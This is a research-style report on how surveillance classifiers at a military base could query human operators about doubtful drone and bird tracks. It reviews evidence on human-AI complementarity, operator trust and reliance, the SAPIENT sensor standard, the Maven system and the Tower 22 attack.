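The gain from 80% to 90% rests on several generous assumptions. The operators were simulated, answered instantly and had constant accuracy. At the base, one answer takes about 15 seconds, so a series of answers about one track could easily take longer than the time available. The tests also included no clutter and no objects outside the system's list of types.

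The most important assumption is that operators know things the classifier doesn't, such as regional differences or intelligence reports. The model accounts for the link between successive answers, but not for mistakes the operator shares with the classifier. If both had only the signal curve, they would probably confuse the same types.

The simulated operators were also no less accurate with ten types than with five. A person would probably make more mistakes comparing ten similar curves than comparing five, so the 16-point gain with ten types is less believable than the gain with five.

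Muesing chose the 45% threshold by hand so that some tracks would get help and others wouldn't. The results therefore show that such a system can adapt to different operators, but not how many questions it should ask.

### Experiments with real people

Real people can help automated military systems. Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that operators who guided a network of unmanned vehicles improved its performance by up to 50%, although not on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. A person and a machine together less often outperform whichever of them is better alone.

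Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People and AI working together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

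The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate. When the people were more accurate, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

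Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

In more than 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. At the base, the operator would instead judge selected tracks, ideally before seeing the system's guess, and the software would combine the evidence. Muesing's system could also learn to ignore a poor operator, whereas people in the experiments often had to work out for themselves how far to trust the AI.

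Some evidence suggests that combining separate judgements works better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) say in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a large example with more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that mixed doctors' and AI models' diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes.

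Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53. In the smaller group of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as they would in a system that sends only some of its tracks to an operator. However, the experiments differed in too many ways to show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

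Berger and colleagues think the earlier results may be too pessimistic because people had little chance to learn. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, which they re-examined, a typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included any feedback. When the AI explained its judgements, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 with feedback, and to fall short of it by 0.31 without. The 0.30 gain is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no study had compared the same task with and without feedback. Operators at the base would rarely learn what an object had been, so they would be working without feedback unless the base trained them on recorded tracks.

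A very accurate AI can also make people less useful as a check. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of medical decisions and found a "dominance trap": when the AI had a large advantage, people intervened less to correct it, and the combination could no longer outperform the AI alone.

### What one accuracy figure hides

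Few of these studies involve anything like watching for threats. In one that does, *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to label simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. The participants worked without AI help because the experiment was meant to provide a baseline for testing an AI assistant later.

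Participants classified each vessel by counting how many of its seven features were suspicious, such as whether its identification transmitter was on. Up to two meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. Each 12-minute session included 30 vessels, whose features changed twice. Average accuracy was 80.8%, so people made a fair number of mistakes even though the rule was simple and required no expertise.

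They missed suspect vessels more often than they wrongly labelled vessels suspect. They recognised 96% to 98% of friendly vessels, depending on the scenario, but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they labelled a vessel suspect, they were right at least 90% of the time. Most errors involved the uncertain category, and people seldom confused a friendly vessel with a suspect one.

A system that used only an operator's average accuracy would misinterpret the answers of an operator who recognises some objects better than others. For example, an operator might recognise 97% of birds but only 70% of drones, and a track might have a 20% chance of being a drone.

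| Operator's answer | Chance of a drone, using separate rates | Chance of a drone, using the average of 83.5% |
|---|---|---|
| "Drone" | 85% | 56% |
| "Bird" | 7% | 5% |

If the system used the average, it would give a warning much too little weight and the answer "bird" slightly too much. Muesing's short version has the same weakness, because it uses one set of error rates for every type. For a task with only two or three types, the full table is small enough to be worth learning.

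### Should the system report too much or too little?

What a system shows people also affects how much they can add. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. A third worked without AI. Another third received boxes from a "restrained" system, which marked only faces detected with high confidence, and the rest used a "zealous" system, which also marked less certain detections.

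The table uses the F1 score, which falls when there are either missed faces or false boxes.

| Method | AI alone | With annotators | Average time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 hours |
| Restrained | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 hours |
| Zealous | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 hours |

Both combinations beat people alone and AI alone, unlike the average combination in the meta-analyses. The zealous system scored lower alone, but annotators using it finished 20% sooner and found more of the faces than those using the restrained system. They could delete a false box with two clicks, whereas adding a missing face could mean adjusting a box across many frames.

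The difference lasted after the researchers removed the AI. Less experienced annotators who had used the restrained system were now slower than the other groups. More experienced annotators who had used it found fewer faces than those who had used the zealous system, perhaps because they had grown used to output with faces missing.

The two systems also used different tracking software, and the researchers had designed the zealous one's tracker with annotators in mind, so its advantage may not come only from reporting more. The reasoning still applies to the base, because an operator can dismiss a gull quickly but may never notice a drone that the system didn't mark. The system could therefore display doubtful objects as candidates without querying the operator about each one. Unlike the annotators, who could take as long as they liked over a video, an operator has to keep up with moving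 objects, so the base would need to limit how many candidates it displayed.

### Queried tracks are hard for people too

The system asks about objects that are difficult for it to identify, often because they are distant, badly lit or partly hidden. These conditions make the objects difficult for the operator too, so an operator's accuracy on ordinary tracks is likely to exaggerate how much accuracy the answers will add.

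In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, the system made 94 errors without help, 70 of them on the 200 doubtful tracks. Asking the operator about those 200 tracks reduced the total to 44, but only because the operator answered 90% of them correctly. An operator who is right 90% of the time overall can do much worse on doubtful tracks.

| Operator's accuracy on the 800 confident tracks | Operator's accuracy on the 200 doubtful tracks | Errors left after asking |
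|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 44 |
| 94% | 75% | 74 |
| 96% | 65% | 94 |

In the middle row, asking the operator removes 20 errors, compared with the 50 expected from the overall figure. In the last row, the operator answers 200 questions and the total doesn't change.

The system would also become overconfident. After one answer of "drone", it would again put the probability that track 41 is a drone at 89%. If the operator is right about only 75% of such tracks, the correct figure is 73%.

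*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing volunteers with GPT-5-mini, a small AI model from 2025, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the full test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, individual volunteers 43.5%, and the majority answer of a small group 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy fell to 28.4%, below the model's 37.7%. Those questions included a larger share from one difficult source, but a rough calculation suggests this explains only about four points of the drop.

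Using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. The model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on the difficult questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. The suggestions made no significant difference when the model was wrong, which is when a surveillance system most needs its operator.

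The study used non-visual tasks and volunteers who were not experts. A trained operator who knows the local birds might do far better on a doubtful track than somebody guessing at a science question. The base can't predict from this study how large the drop will be, but the results show why it is important to measure it.

### Mistakes that both make

According to Campagner and colleagues, if a person and an AI are combined in a way that keeps any answer they agree on, the combination can beat the AI only by correcting more mistakes than it introduces. In the middle row of the last table, the operator might be right about 50 of the system's 70 mistakes and wrong about 30 of the tracks the system got right, for a net gain of 20. The system's other 20 mistakes would remain because the operator made them too.

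A better rule for choosing between the two answers could avoid some of the 30 new mistakes, but it couldn't fix the 20 shared ones. If the operator shared 45 of the system's mistakes, even a perfect rule would leave those 45. The number of shared mistakes therefore limits how accurate any fusion method can be.

People seem to share fewer mistakes with an AI model than another model does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people with two AI models on judgements about AI safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive. The correlation in mistakes was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases. Always picking the right answer when either had it would give an accuracy of 78% to 79% for a person–model pair and 75% for the two models. A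 base deciding between an operator's judgement and a second classifier should therefore compare how often each shares the first classifier's mistakes, as well as how accurate each is.

Shared mistakes matter more as the number of types grows. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) estimates the highest correlation at which combining a person and an AI can still improve accuracy. In its tests on everyday photographs, the limit was about 0.75 with two types and 0.25 with ten. An operator who shares many of the classifier's mistakes might therefore still help with "Drone or bird?" but add nothing when asked to choose among ten models of drone.

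Disguised drones could make the operator and the classifier especially likely to make the same mistake. Both may identify a drone as a bird, and their agreement would raise the system's confidence in the wrong answer. The operator would be more likely to correct the error if shown the object's speed and recent path as well as the picture.

To find out what its operators add, the base should test them on recorded tracks that the system would have queried, and note which mistakes they share with the classifier. With 200 such tracks, a measured accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Muesing's method estimates an operator's accuracy on the right kind of case, because it uses only tracks that the system has handed over. But it never receives the tracks' true types, and shared mistakes would make the operator look more accurate than they are. The base would therefore still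 need some recorded tracks to check the method's estimates.

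## How do queries change the operator's trust in the system?

Besides answering queries, an operator watching the display may notice a mistake on a track that no query covered. Queries could make that more or less likely, depending on what they lead the operator to believe about the other tracks.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the operator's belief that the system will label objects correctly. An operator relies on the system by accepting its labels and not checking the tracks it doesn't flag. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people check. An operator who distrusts the system may still rely on it on a busy night because there is no time to check its labels.

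Operators' trust is well placed when they rely on the system as much as its accuracy warrants. If 97% of the classifier's confident labels are correct in clear weather but only 80% in fog, the operator should check more of them in fog. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes two errors. Misuse is relying too much, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot and fails to step in. Disuse is relying too little. Its example is Army drone operators who reject a highly reliable automatic landing feature and land by hand, which involves a complex checklist and more risk of error.

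Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that people who rely too much on software can make two kinds of mistake. They may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software raised no alert. Queries are mostly relevant to the second kind, since an operator may take the absence of a query as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What an operator might conclude from a query

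When the system asks about track 41 and the picture is ambiguous, the operator learns that the system can detect some of its own hard cases. That is a good reason to trust its other labels more, but the operator may go further and conclude that every label without a query is correct.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, the system was right on 91% of all tracks and on 97% of the 800 it was confident about. An operator is right to trust those 800 more than the average track, but wrong to treat them as certain, because 24 of them are errors that never trigger a query.

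Suppose that without queries, an operator who glanced over the whole display would catch 8 of those 24 errors, and that with queries the operator stops looking. Queries corrected 50 errors in that example, so the base still has far fewer errors, but the total harm could be greater. If the 8 errors are drones labelled as birds, at 10 units of harm each, missing them does 80 units of harm, while correcting 50 needless alerts, at 1 unit each, prevents only 50.

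Experiments show that people often rely on software more sensibly when they know how often it is right, and that they miss errors the software doesn't mark. The experiments described below did not compare operators who received queries with operators who didn't, so any effect of queries, in either direction, is an inference.

### Errors without a mark

The closest evidence on complacency about unqueried tracks comes from a Canadian defence laboratory. In *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998), participants followed up to eight simulated targets, such as vessels. Every 40 seconds the screen listed new signals, some from targets and some from noise, and participants had to match each target to its latest signal.

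Participants could hand any target over to an automatic tracker, which searched the area around the target's last position for the most likely signal. If the tracker found no signal, it put an X in the target's marker, and the participant could take over. The X worked much like a query. But if the tracker chose the wrong signal, the marker looked normal.

Eight people used three versions of the tracker, which could correctly follow about 53%, 70% and 78% of the targets. With the better versions, people and tracker together lost and missed fewer targets, but the total number of wrong matches did not change significantly. The participants made fewer wrong matches themselves but left more of the tracker's wrong matches uncorrected, especially the four who used the tracker most.

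| Targets the tracker could follow | Heavy users: own wrong matches | Heavy users: tracker's wrong matches | Light users: own wrong matches | Light users: tracker's wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 78% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Most wrong matches happened when two targets passed close together. In the scenario with the clearest examples, the best tracker's wrong matches reached 10.9% among the heavy users. These errors often left a strange kink in the target's trail, and a score display also gave evidence of them. Participants had time to check for them, because with the best tracker they typically finished in under 20 of the 40 seconds. McFadden and colleagues conclude that people failed to monitor a tracker they saw as reliable.

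Heavy users gave the tracker more targets, so it had more chances to make mistakes. Eight people is also a small sample, and there was no version without the X for comparison. The experiment shows that people overlook unmarked errors while software marks others, but not that the marks made them less watchful.

In a second experiment, 20 people used one tracker that could follow 89% of targets and another that could follow 60%. Seventeen of them used both about equally, apparently regardless of accuracy. This may have been sensible, because even a poor tracker could save work when handing over a target was easy and participants saw an X whenever the tracker lost one.

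A prompt about one object can also distract people from another. In a test of 115 professional airport screeners, an explosives detector sometimes marked the wrong part of an X-ray image when there was a knife elsewhere in it. The screeners missed more knives on those images than when the detector marked nothing. That may be a failure of attention rather than misplaced trust, but a query about a gull could similarly cause an operator to miss a nearby drone.

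### Telling people how often the system is right

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested three ways of stating a system's accuracy. Sixty participants at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in the drones' photographs. The flying task and the photographs were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it found somebody and otherwise stayed silent. Participants could rely on the detector or switch displays to check the photographs themselves, but checking hurt their score on the flying task.

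Over 50 trials, the less accurate detector found 13 threats, missed 2, gave 11 false alarms and was correctly silent 24 times. One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, 74%. Another learned its predictive values: 54% of its alerts and 92% of its silences were correct. The third learned that the detector found 87% of threats and stayed silent on 69% of the trials without a threat.

| Information given | Rated trust, out of 100 | Silent trials left unchecked | Total score, out of 15 |
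|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53 | 47% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | 53 | 84% | 11.0 |
| Detection and correct-silence rates | 59 | 38% | 9.9 |

The wording greatly affected what people checked but did not significantly affect how much they said they trusted the detector. The third group gave the highest trust ratings and left the fewest silent trials unchecked. With a more accurate detector, the three groups left 80%, 91% and 60% of silent trials unchecked, in the same order. Across both detectors, the third group left a significantly smaller share unchecked than the other two.

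Detection rates are hard to use because operators have to combine them with how common threats are. Du and colleagues give the example of a baggage scanner that detects 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags. If only 1% of bags contain a threat, just 16% of its alarms are real. At the base, "the system recognises 95% of drones" would therefore be less useful than "about 3 of every 100 tracks the system doesn't ask about have the wrong label". Du and colleagues also cite research showing that people reason better with counts like these than with probabilities.

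They describe the second group's behaviour as close to ideal because it left 84% of silent trials unchecked, which is near the 92% of silences that were correct. That standard is doubtful. If people can't tell which silent trials hide a threat, checking a random 8% of those trials will find only 8% of the hidden threats. It is better to check every silent trial or none, depending on whether a check is worth the effort. Finding a missed threat in the game earned at most 5 points, so a check was worth up to 0.4 points on average. With the earlier penalties, a reliable look at an object with an 8% chance of being a drone would be worth up to 0.8 units. If looking takes little effort, the operator should do it every time. Leaving 84% unchecked could therefore mean too many checks in the game and too few at the base.

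Two Canadian studies that Du and colleagues review used an aid even more like a system that asks for help. In the first, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, people in a combat simulation used the aid to distinguish friend from foe. Its "friendly" label was always correct, but "unknown" could mean friendly, hostile or neutral. Telling participants how far they could trust the aid's response improved trust and reliance. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways to display that information. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the information with the rest of the aid's output instead of showing it separately, and when it used a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart.

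Similar information has not always helped. Du and colleagues mention a sonar experiment in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise. In a simulated search for ships on a naval radar screen, aids that directed people's attention helped, but making the aids more transparent did not improve performance.

Telling operators how confident the system is can also make their work easier. *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2009) studied semi-automated camera surveillance at the University of Nottingham. Operators' workload fell significantly when the system gave them reliable information about its confidence. Making the system more accurate had no detectable effect on workload, perhaps because operators still didn't know which outputs needed checking. *Semi-automated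 CCTV surveillance* (2013), by the same researchers, used a simulated system for detecting and tracking people. Reliable confidence information again reduced workload, and it also increased operators' spare mental capacity.

Lower workload doesn't prove that operators' trust is well placed. They may have had more capacity to spare because they were checking less, which is safe only if the system's stated confidence is accurate. A display that wrongly read "bird, 97%" over a convincing decoy would also reduce their workload.

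### False alarms, misses and needless queries

Many false alarms tend to make people respond less readily to the next alarm, while misses tend to make them more likely to check when the system is silent. Knocton (2020) explains in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* that designers usually make mine detectors highly sensitive so that they miss few mines, and that the resulting false alarms tend to lower operators' trust and reliance.

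Trust ratings don't always follow this pattern. In a 2023 experiment, 50 students looked for mines in 340 sonar images with advice from a target recogniser and from a supposed human teammate, whose advice actually came from the computer. The recogniser was wrong on about 31% of the images for all students, but its errors were mostly false alarms for half of them and mostly misses for the other half. The teammate was wrong about as often, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses.

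Students' trust in the recogniser fell over the session by about the same amount in both groups, but the type of error affected their trust in their teammate and themselves. Students whose recogniser gave few false alarms trusted the teammate more, though the difference was barely significant, and only they became more confident in their own judgement. They may have found mines that the recogniser missed and credited themselves. The students received no feedback during the main trials, so they may have mistaken many false alarms for real mines.

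They had also heard beforehand that the recogniser compared objects with known features of mines. Knowing this may have made its false alarms seem reasonable, and earlier research had found that explaining errors helps preserve trust.

Needless queries probably damage trust in the same way as false alarms, since each interrupts the operator for no apparent reason. Operators may react like the driver who set a robot's temperature limit very high to avoid further questions. Queries with obvious answers are probably the worst. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust falls when automation makes errors on targets that look easy to the operator. An operator asked about an unmistakable gull might likewise wonder what else the system can't recognise.

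Worthwhile queries can also look needless, such as those about objects like track 43, because 19 out of 20 of these objects are birds. After a few evenings, the operator may start answering "bird" without looking, which would make the query less useful, just as copying a displayed guess does.

The base should therefore explain during training that the system asks about some objects that are probably birds because a mistake would be serious. Putting the explanation in the query would reveal the system's guess.

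More queries also mean more work, which may reduce trust even when each query is justified. Pearson (2016) asked 126 undergraduates, with an average age of 19, to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Higher workload was associated with lower trust in the tool, but may not have caused it. The result also may not apply to military operators, because *Leading the Convoy* found that undergraduates and 29 members of special operations forces made different decisions.

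Soldiers' trust can also be hard to predict. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a target identification aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The difference in trust was smaller than they expected, and it depended on fatigue. The most tired operators trusted the 90% aid more, and the 70% aid less, than the others did. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that trust may change over a long shift.

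### Spot checks on confident tracks

A system could guard against operator complacency by sometimes querying the operator about high-confidence tracks. If these spot checks look like ordinary queries, the operator can't assume that a query always means the system is uncertain, or that a track without one is safe. The operator would also keep reviewing some tracks that would otherwise go unchecked.

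The case for spot checks rests mostly on reasoning. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite provides some indirect support. It found that people made more over-reliance errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures may keep people alert.

If the system picks 5% of the 800 confident tracks at random, it adds 40 queries, which would take about 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. On average, 1.2 of the 40 tracks would have the wrong label. An operator who is right 90% of the time would disagree with the system on about five of them, and the system would be wrong in only about one of those five cases. A disagreement should therefore lead to another look, perhaps with a different camera or a second operator, rather than an automatic change of label.

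Spot checks are also a slow way to measure the system's accuracy. Even if 3% of confident labels were wrong, 100 random checks would find no errors about one time in 20. An operator who saw 100 correct labels in a row might become more complacent.

Test queries could achieve more for the same effort if they included recorded tracks that the system once labelled confidently but wrongly. As soon as the operator responded, the software would show that the track was a recording, and it would not send the track to the guards. Operators would then see real failures often enough to remember them, but they would also need to know that such failures are less common than the recordings suggest.

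### Feedback and training

Feedback should help operators match their reliance to the system's accuracy, but a running score may be too vague. McFadden and colleagues' first group had a running score and still missed the tracker's errors. They had to switch to another table to see the tracker's own score, and it didn't identify which target was wrong. A replay at the end of a shift would be more specific, since it could show the picture, the operator's answer, the system's label and, if known, what the object was.

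When the correct answer to a query is unknown, the software shouldn't count the operator's agreement with the classifier as correct, because that would reward the operator for sharing the classifier's mistakes.

Training can cover the conditions in which the system is known to fail. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, an operator who knew that wrong matches happen when targets pass close together would have known when to check. Where the software can detect a risky condition, it is better to have that condition trigger a query, so that a near pass prompts "Are these two tracks the right way round?" Training can then focus on failures that the software can't detect, such as disguised drones.

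Experience with a system's failures seems to help operators reject its bad advice. In a simulation with 60 teams, each with one person and two software agents, experienced operators accepted significantly fewer of the agents' inappropriate recommendations.

A May 2025 experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests that military education may help as well. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge from wing and tail shape whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

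| Group | Changed answer, well-tested adviser | Changed answer, adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| 702 civilians of similar age and education | 11.7% | 11.4% |

The cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing but made little distinction between AI and human advice. Neither factor significantly affected the civilians' responses. The cadets' result is encouraging for a system that admits its limits, because it suggests that some users will adjust when they hear about those limits.

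However, Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description contained no information about the adviser's accuracy. The cadets followed a sensible cue, but the experiment can't show that they would rely more on an adviser that was more accurate. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians were barely better than chance, so they had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

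Schulze and colleagues are planning a more direct test. They will add to their vessel-classification task an AI assistant that learns experts' decision patterns and estimates its own reliability in each situation, then examine whether this leads to well-placed trust as well as better performance. Their first results suggest that operators may misjudge themselves, too. Participants answered only 57% to 67% of true-or-false questions about recent events in the simulation correctly, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. An operator this overconfident could understand the system's limits and still fail to check a track that needed it.

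## What do fielded systems and military rules provide for?

Most of the evidence so far comes from calculations, simulations and laboratory experiments. Armed forces already use software that alerts people and seeks their approval, but software that sends them queries is harder to find. Britain's SAPIENT standard for counter-drone sensors has no message designed for queries, and US officials have described the Maven Smart System as software whose output people check. Military rules require human judgement over weapons but do not specify when a surveillance system should request it.

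### How SAPIENT works

SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) is a common format for the messages that sensors and software exchange, so that a base can connect one company's radar to another's camera. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, developed it with industry.

Under the *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), a camera that joins the network first registers, declaring what it can detect, how large its errors are and which tasks it accepts. It then processes its own pictures and sends short detection reports. A report on track 41 would give the time, the position and an object number. It could also include a confidence that the object is real, a list of possible types with a confidence for each, and a link to a picture.

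A fusion module, now called a fusion node, combines the reports into tracks and assigns tasks to the sensors, such as pointing a camera at a particular spot or lowering a radar's detection threshold. The sensor accepts or rejects the task, and a camera that finds nothing at the spot reports that.

The format limits how well the fusion node can measure uncertainty about an object's type. A sensor may report a confidence for every type or only for the most likely one. If it reports only "drone, 50%", the fusion node can't calculate the entropy, because the other probabilities are missing. A sensor should report the type "Unknown" only when it has ruled out all the other types. If it can't tell which type fits, it has to report low confidences instead.

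### Could SAPIENT carry a query?

Marshall and colleagues define nine types of message, and none is a question to the operator. The closest is the alert, which the fusion node sends to the operator's display. One kind of alert, a "warning", marks something that "may need a human to review it". It can include a picture, a location, a confidence and a priority.

The standard acknowledgement of an alert has no field for the object's type. It contains the alert's number, a status (accepted, rejected or cancelled) and an optional reason in free text. An operator who rejects an alert about track 41 might mean that the object is a bird, that somebody is already dealing with it, or that there is no time to look. As with any request for approval, the software can't safely treat the rejection as evidence of a bird.

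Sensors, by contrast, can request permission from the fusion node. A scanner sends an alert to request a switch to a detailed scan, and the fusion node may reject the request and instruct the scanner to retry in ten seconds.

Designers could still build a query from the existing messages, because the list of things that can join the network includes "human". An operator's console could register as a sensor, declare the operator's error rates and accept tasks. The table shows how this might work, as inferred from the message formats. The document's worked examples involve only a camera.

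| Part of the query | Message that could carry it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | Location in a "look at" task | Another object may be close by |
| Question and options | Free-text description of the task | Suppliers may word it differently |
| Deadline | End time of the task | The console must display it |
| Answer | Detection report with types and confidences | The operator's confidence may be poorly calibrated |
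| "Can't tell" | Acknowledgement marked "failed", with a reason | Software must tell this apart from a fault |

A detection report can also list related detections. If the operator's report listed the camera detection the operator had looked at, the report would show that both judgements came from the same picture, and the fusion node could avoid counting that picture twice.

These details come from version 7, published in early 2023. Any of them could differ in the second version of its successor, BSI Flex 335, published by Britain's national standards body (BSI, 2024).

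### What the fusion node shows people

SAPIENT's designers wanted to spare operators from watching screens. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, by Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, describes an early demonstration with live sensors and people acting as intruders. Without human control, the system directed its sensors, combined their reports and compensated for compromised sensors. The fusion node could fetch a small picture of a particular detection for the user to verify, but the sensors did not routinely send pictures. *From UK prototype to Nato standard*, a promotional account published by sUAS News in June 2026, describes alerts that often come with a snapshot.

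People therefore review what the fusion node flags, and it flags objects mainly because they look threatening. A track with a 97% chance of being a bird might never reach the operator, even if the 3% chance that it is something else would justify a question. However, the standard covers only the messages, so suppliers can choose how their systems decide to send them. A supplier could have the system send a warning whenever an answer would be valuable enough, and the operator would see an ordinary alert.

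### SAPIENT's standing in Britain and NATO

The Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology, according to the government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. The page also calls BSI Flex 335 a British Standard, but Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files*, which accompany it, include a notice that it should not be regarded as one. A BSI Flex is produced more quickly, and its publisher expects to revise it.

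NATO's position is less settled. Savage (2023) reported for Janes, a defence publisher, that NATO planned to make SAPIENT a standardisation agreement, or STANAG, after a year-long process requiring approval from 14 countries. The British guidance now refers to a standardisation recommendation, or STANREC. *NATO Standardization Process* (NATO Standardization Office, 2018) explains that a STANREC only recommends useful practices, whereas a STANAG is a commitment.

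Accounts also differ on whether NATO has finished adopting SAPIENT. Defence Online (2026) treats the recommendation as adopted and says it is making compliance a practical requirement for companies that want to sell to NATO members. The British guidance still says that NATO "will be adopting" SAPIENT, and sUAS News describes a decision on a full agreement as pending.

SAPIENT is in use outside the laboratory, whatever its formal status. Dstl's *Security breach averted* credits it with helping Dutch forces intercept many unauthorised drones during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. In April 2026, about 500 military personnel and specialists took part in a NATO counter-drone exercise in Romania, where one company's SAPIENT-compliant software combined tracks from several sensors and ran the operator's display. Defence Online presents this as a successful test of connecting equipment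 from different suppliers, but gives no figures for identification errors or operator workload, so the article doesn't show how well people and software identified drones together.

### Maven and the human check

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help the US military find and prioritise targets. The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* describes its use in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. The system includes Anthropic's AI model Claude, and a source familiar with the military's use of Claude told the newspaper that people, not Claude, decide what to strike.

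In a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. On this account, people review all the output that the military acts on, regardless of the software's confidence in it. That covers more than SAPIENT's alerts and much more than queries about doubtful objects. It still leaves out anything the software fails to detect, unless somebody happens to look in the right place.

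Manson also reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow. Human checks could therefore correct many errors, especially in bad weather. But one officer said that Maven let him approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the average time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. If every target is reviewed at that pace, a clear picture of a tank gets the same attention as a doubtful one. A system that estimated its uncertainty accurately could help people spend more time on the doubtful ones.

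These statements describe the military's general practice and don't show whether Maven also ranks detections by uncertainty or uses a reviewer's correction to update its estimates.

### What a query at Tower 22 would have needed

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and injuring dozens. Early press reports, citing US officials, suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone that was returning at about the same time. But within days, officials described a preliminary assessment that the drone had instead probably flown too low for the base to detect.

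If the later account is right, no query could have helped, because the system would have had no track to ask about. The base would have needed another sensor or a better-placed one. The mix-up is therefore a doubtful explanation of the attack but a realistic problem for any base that flies its own drones.

Suppose a base has one drone out and its radar shows two objects approaching. Judged separately, each looks 90% likely to be the returning drone. A system that evaluates one track at a time would assign high confidence to both identifications and not query the operator. But they can't both be the returning drone. Either only the first is hostile, only the second is, or both are, in the ratio 9 to 9 to 1. Each track therefore has a 53% chance of being hostile.

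To detect this, the system needs a count of the friendly drones in the air. SAPIENT's list of types separates military drones from commercial ones but has no categories for friendly or hostile drones. However, a detection report has an optional field for an object's identity, such as a serial number, so the system could recognise a friendly drone that broadcasts its identity.

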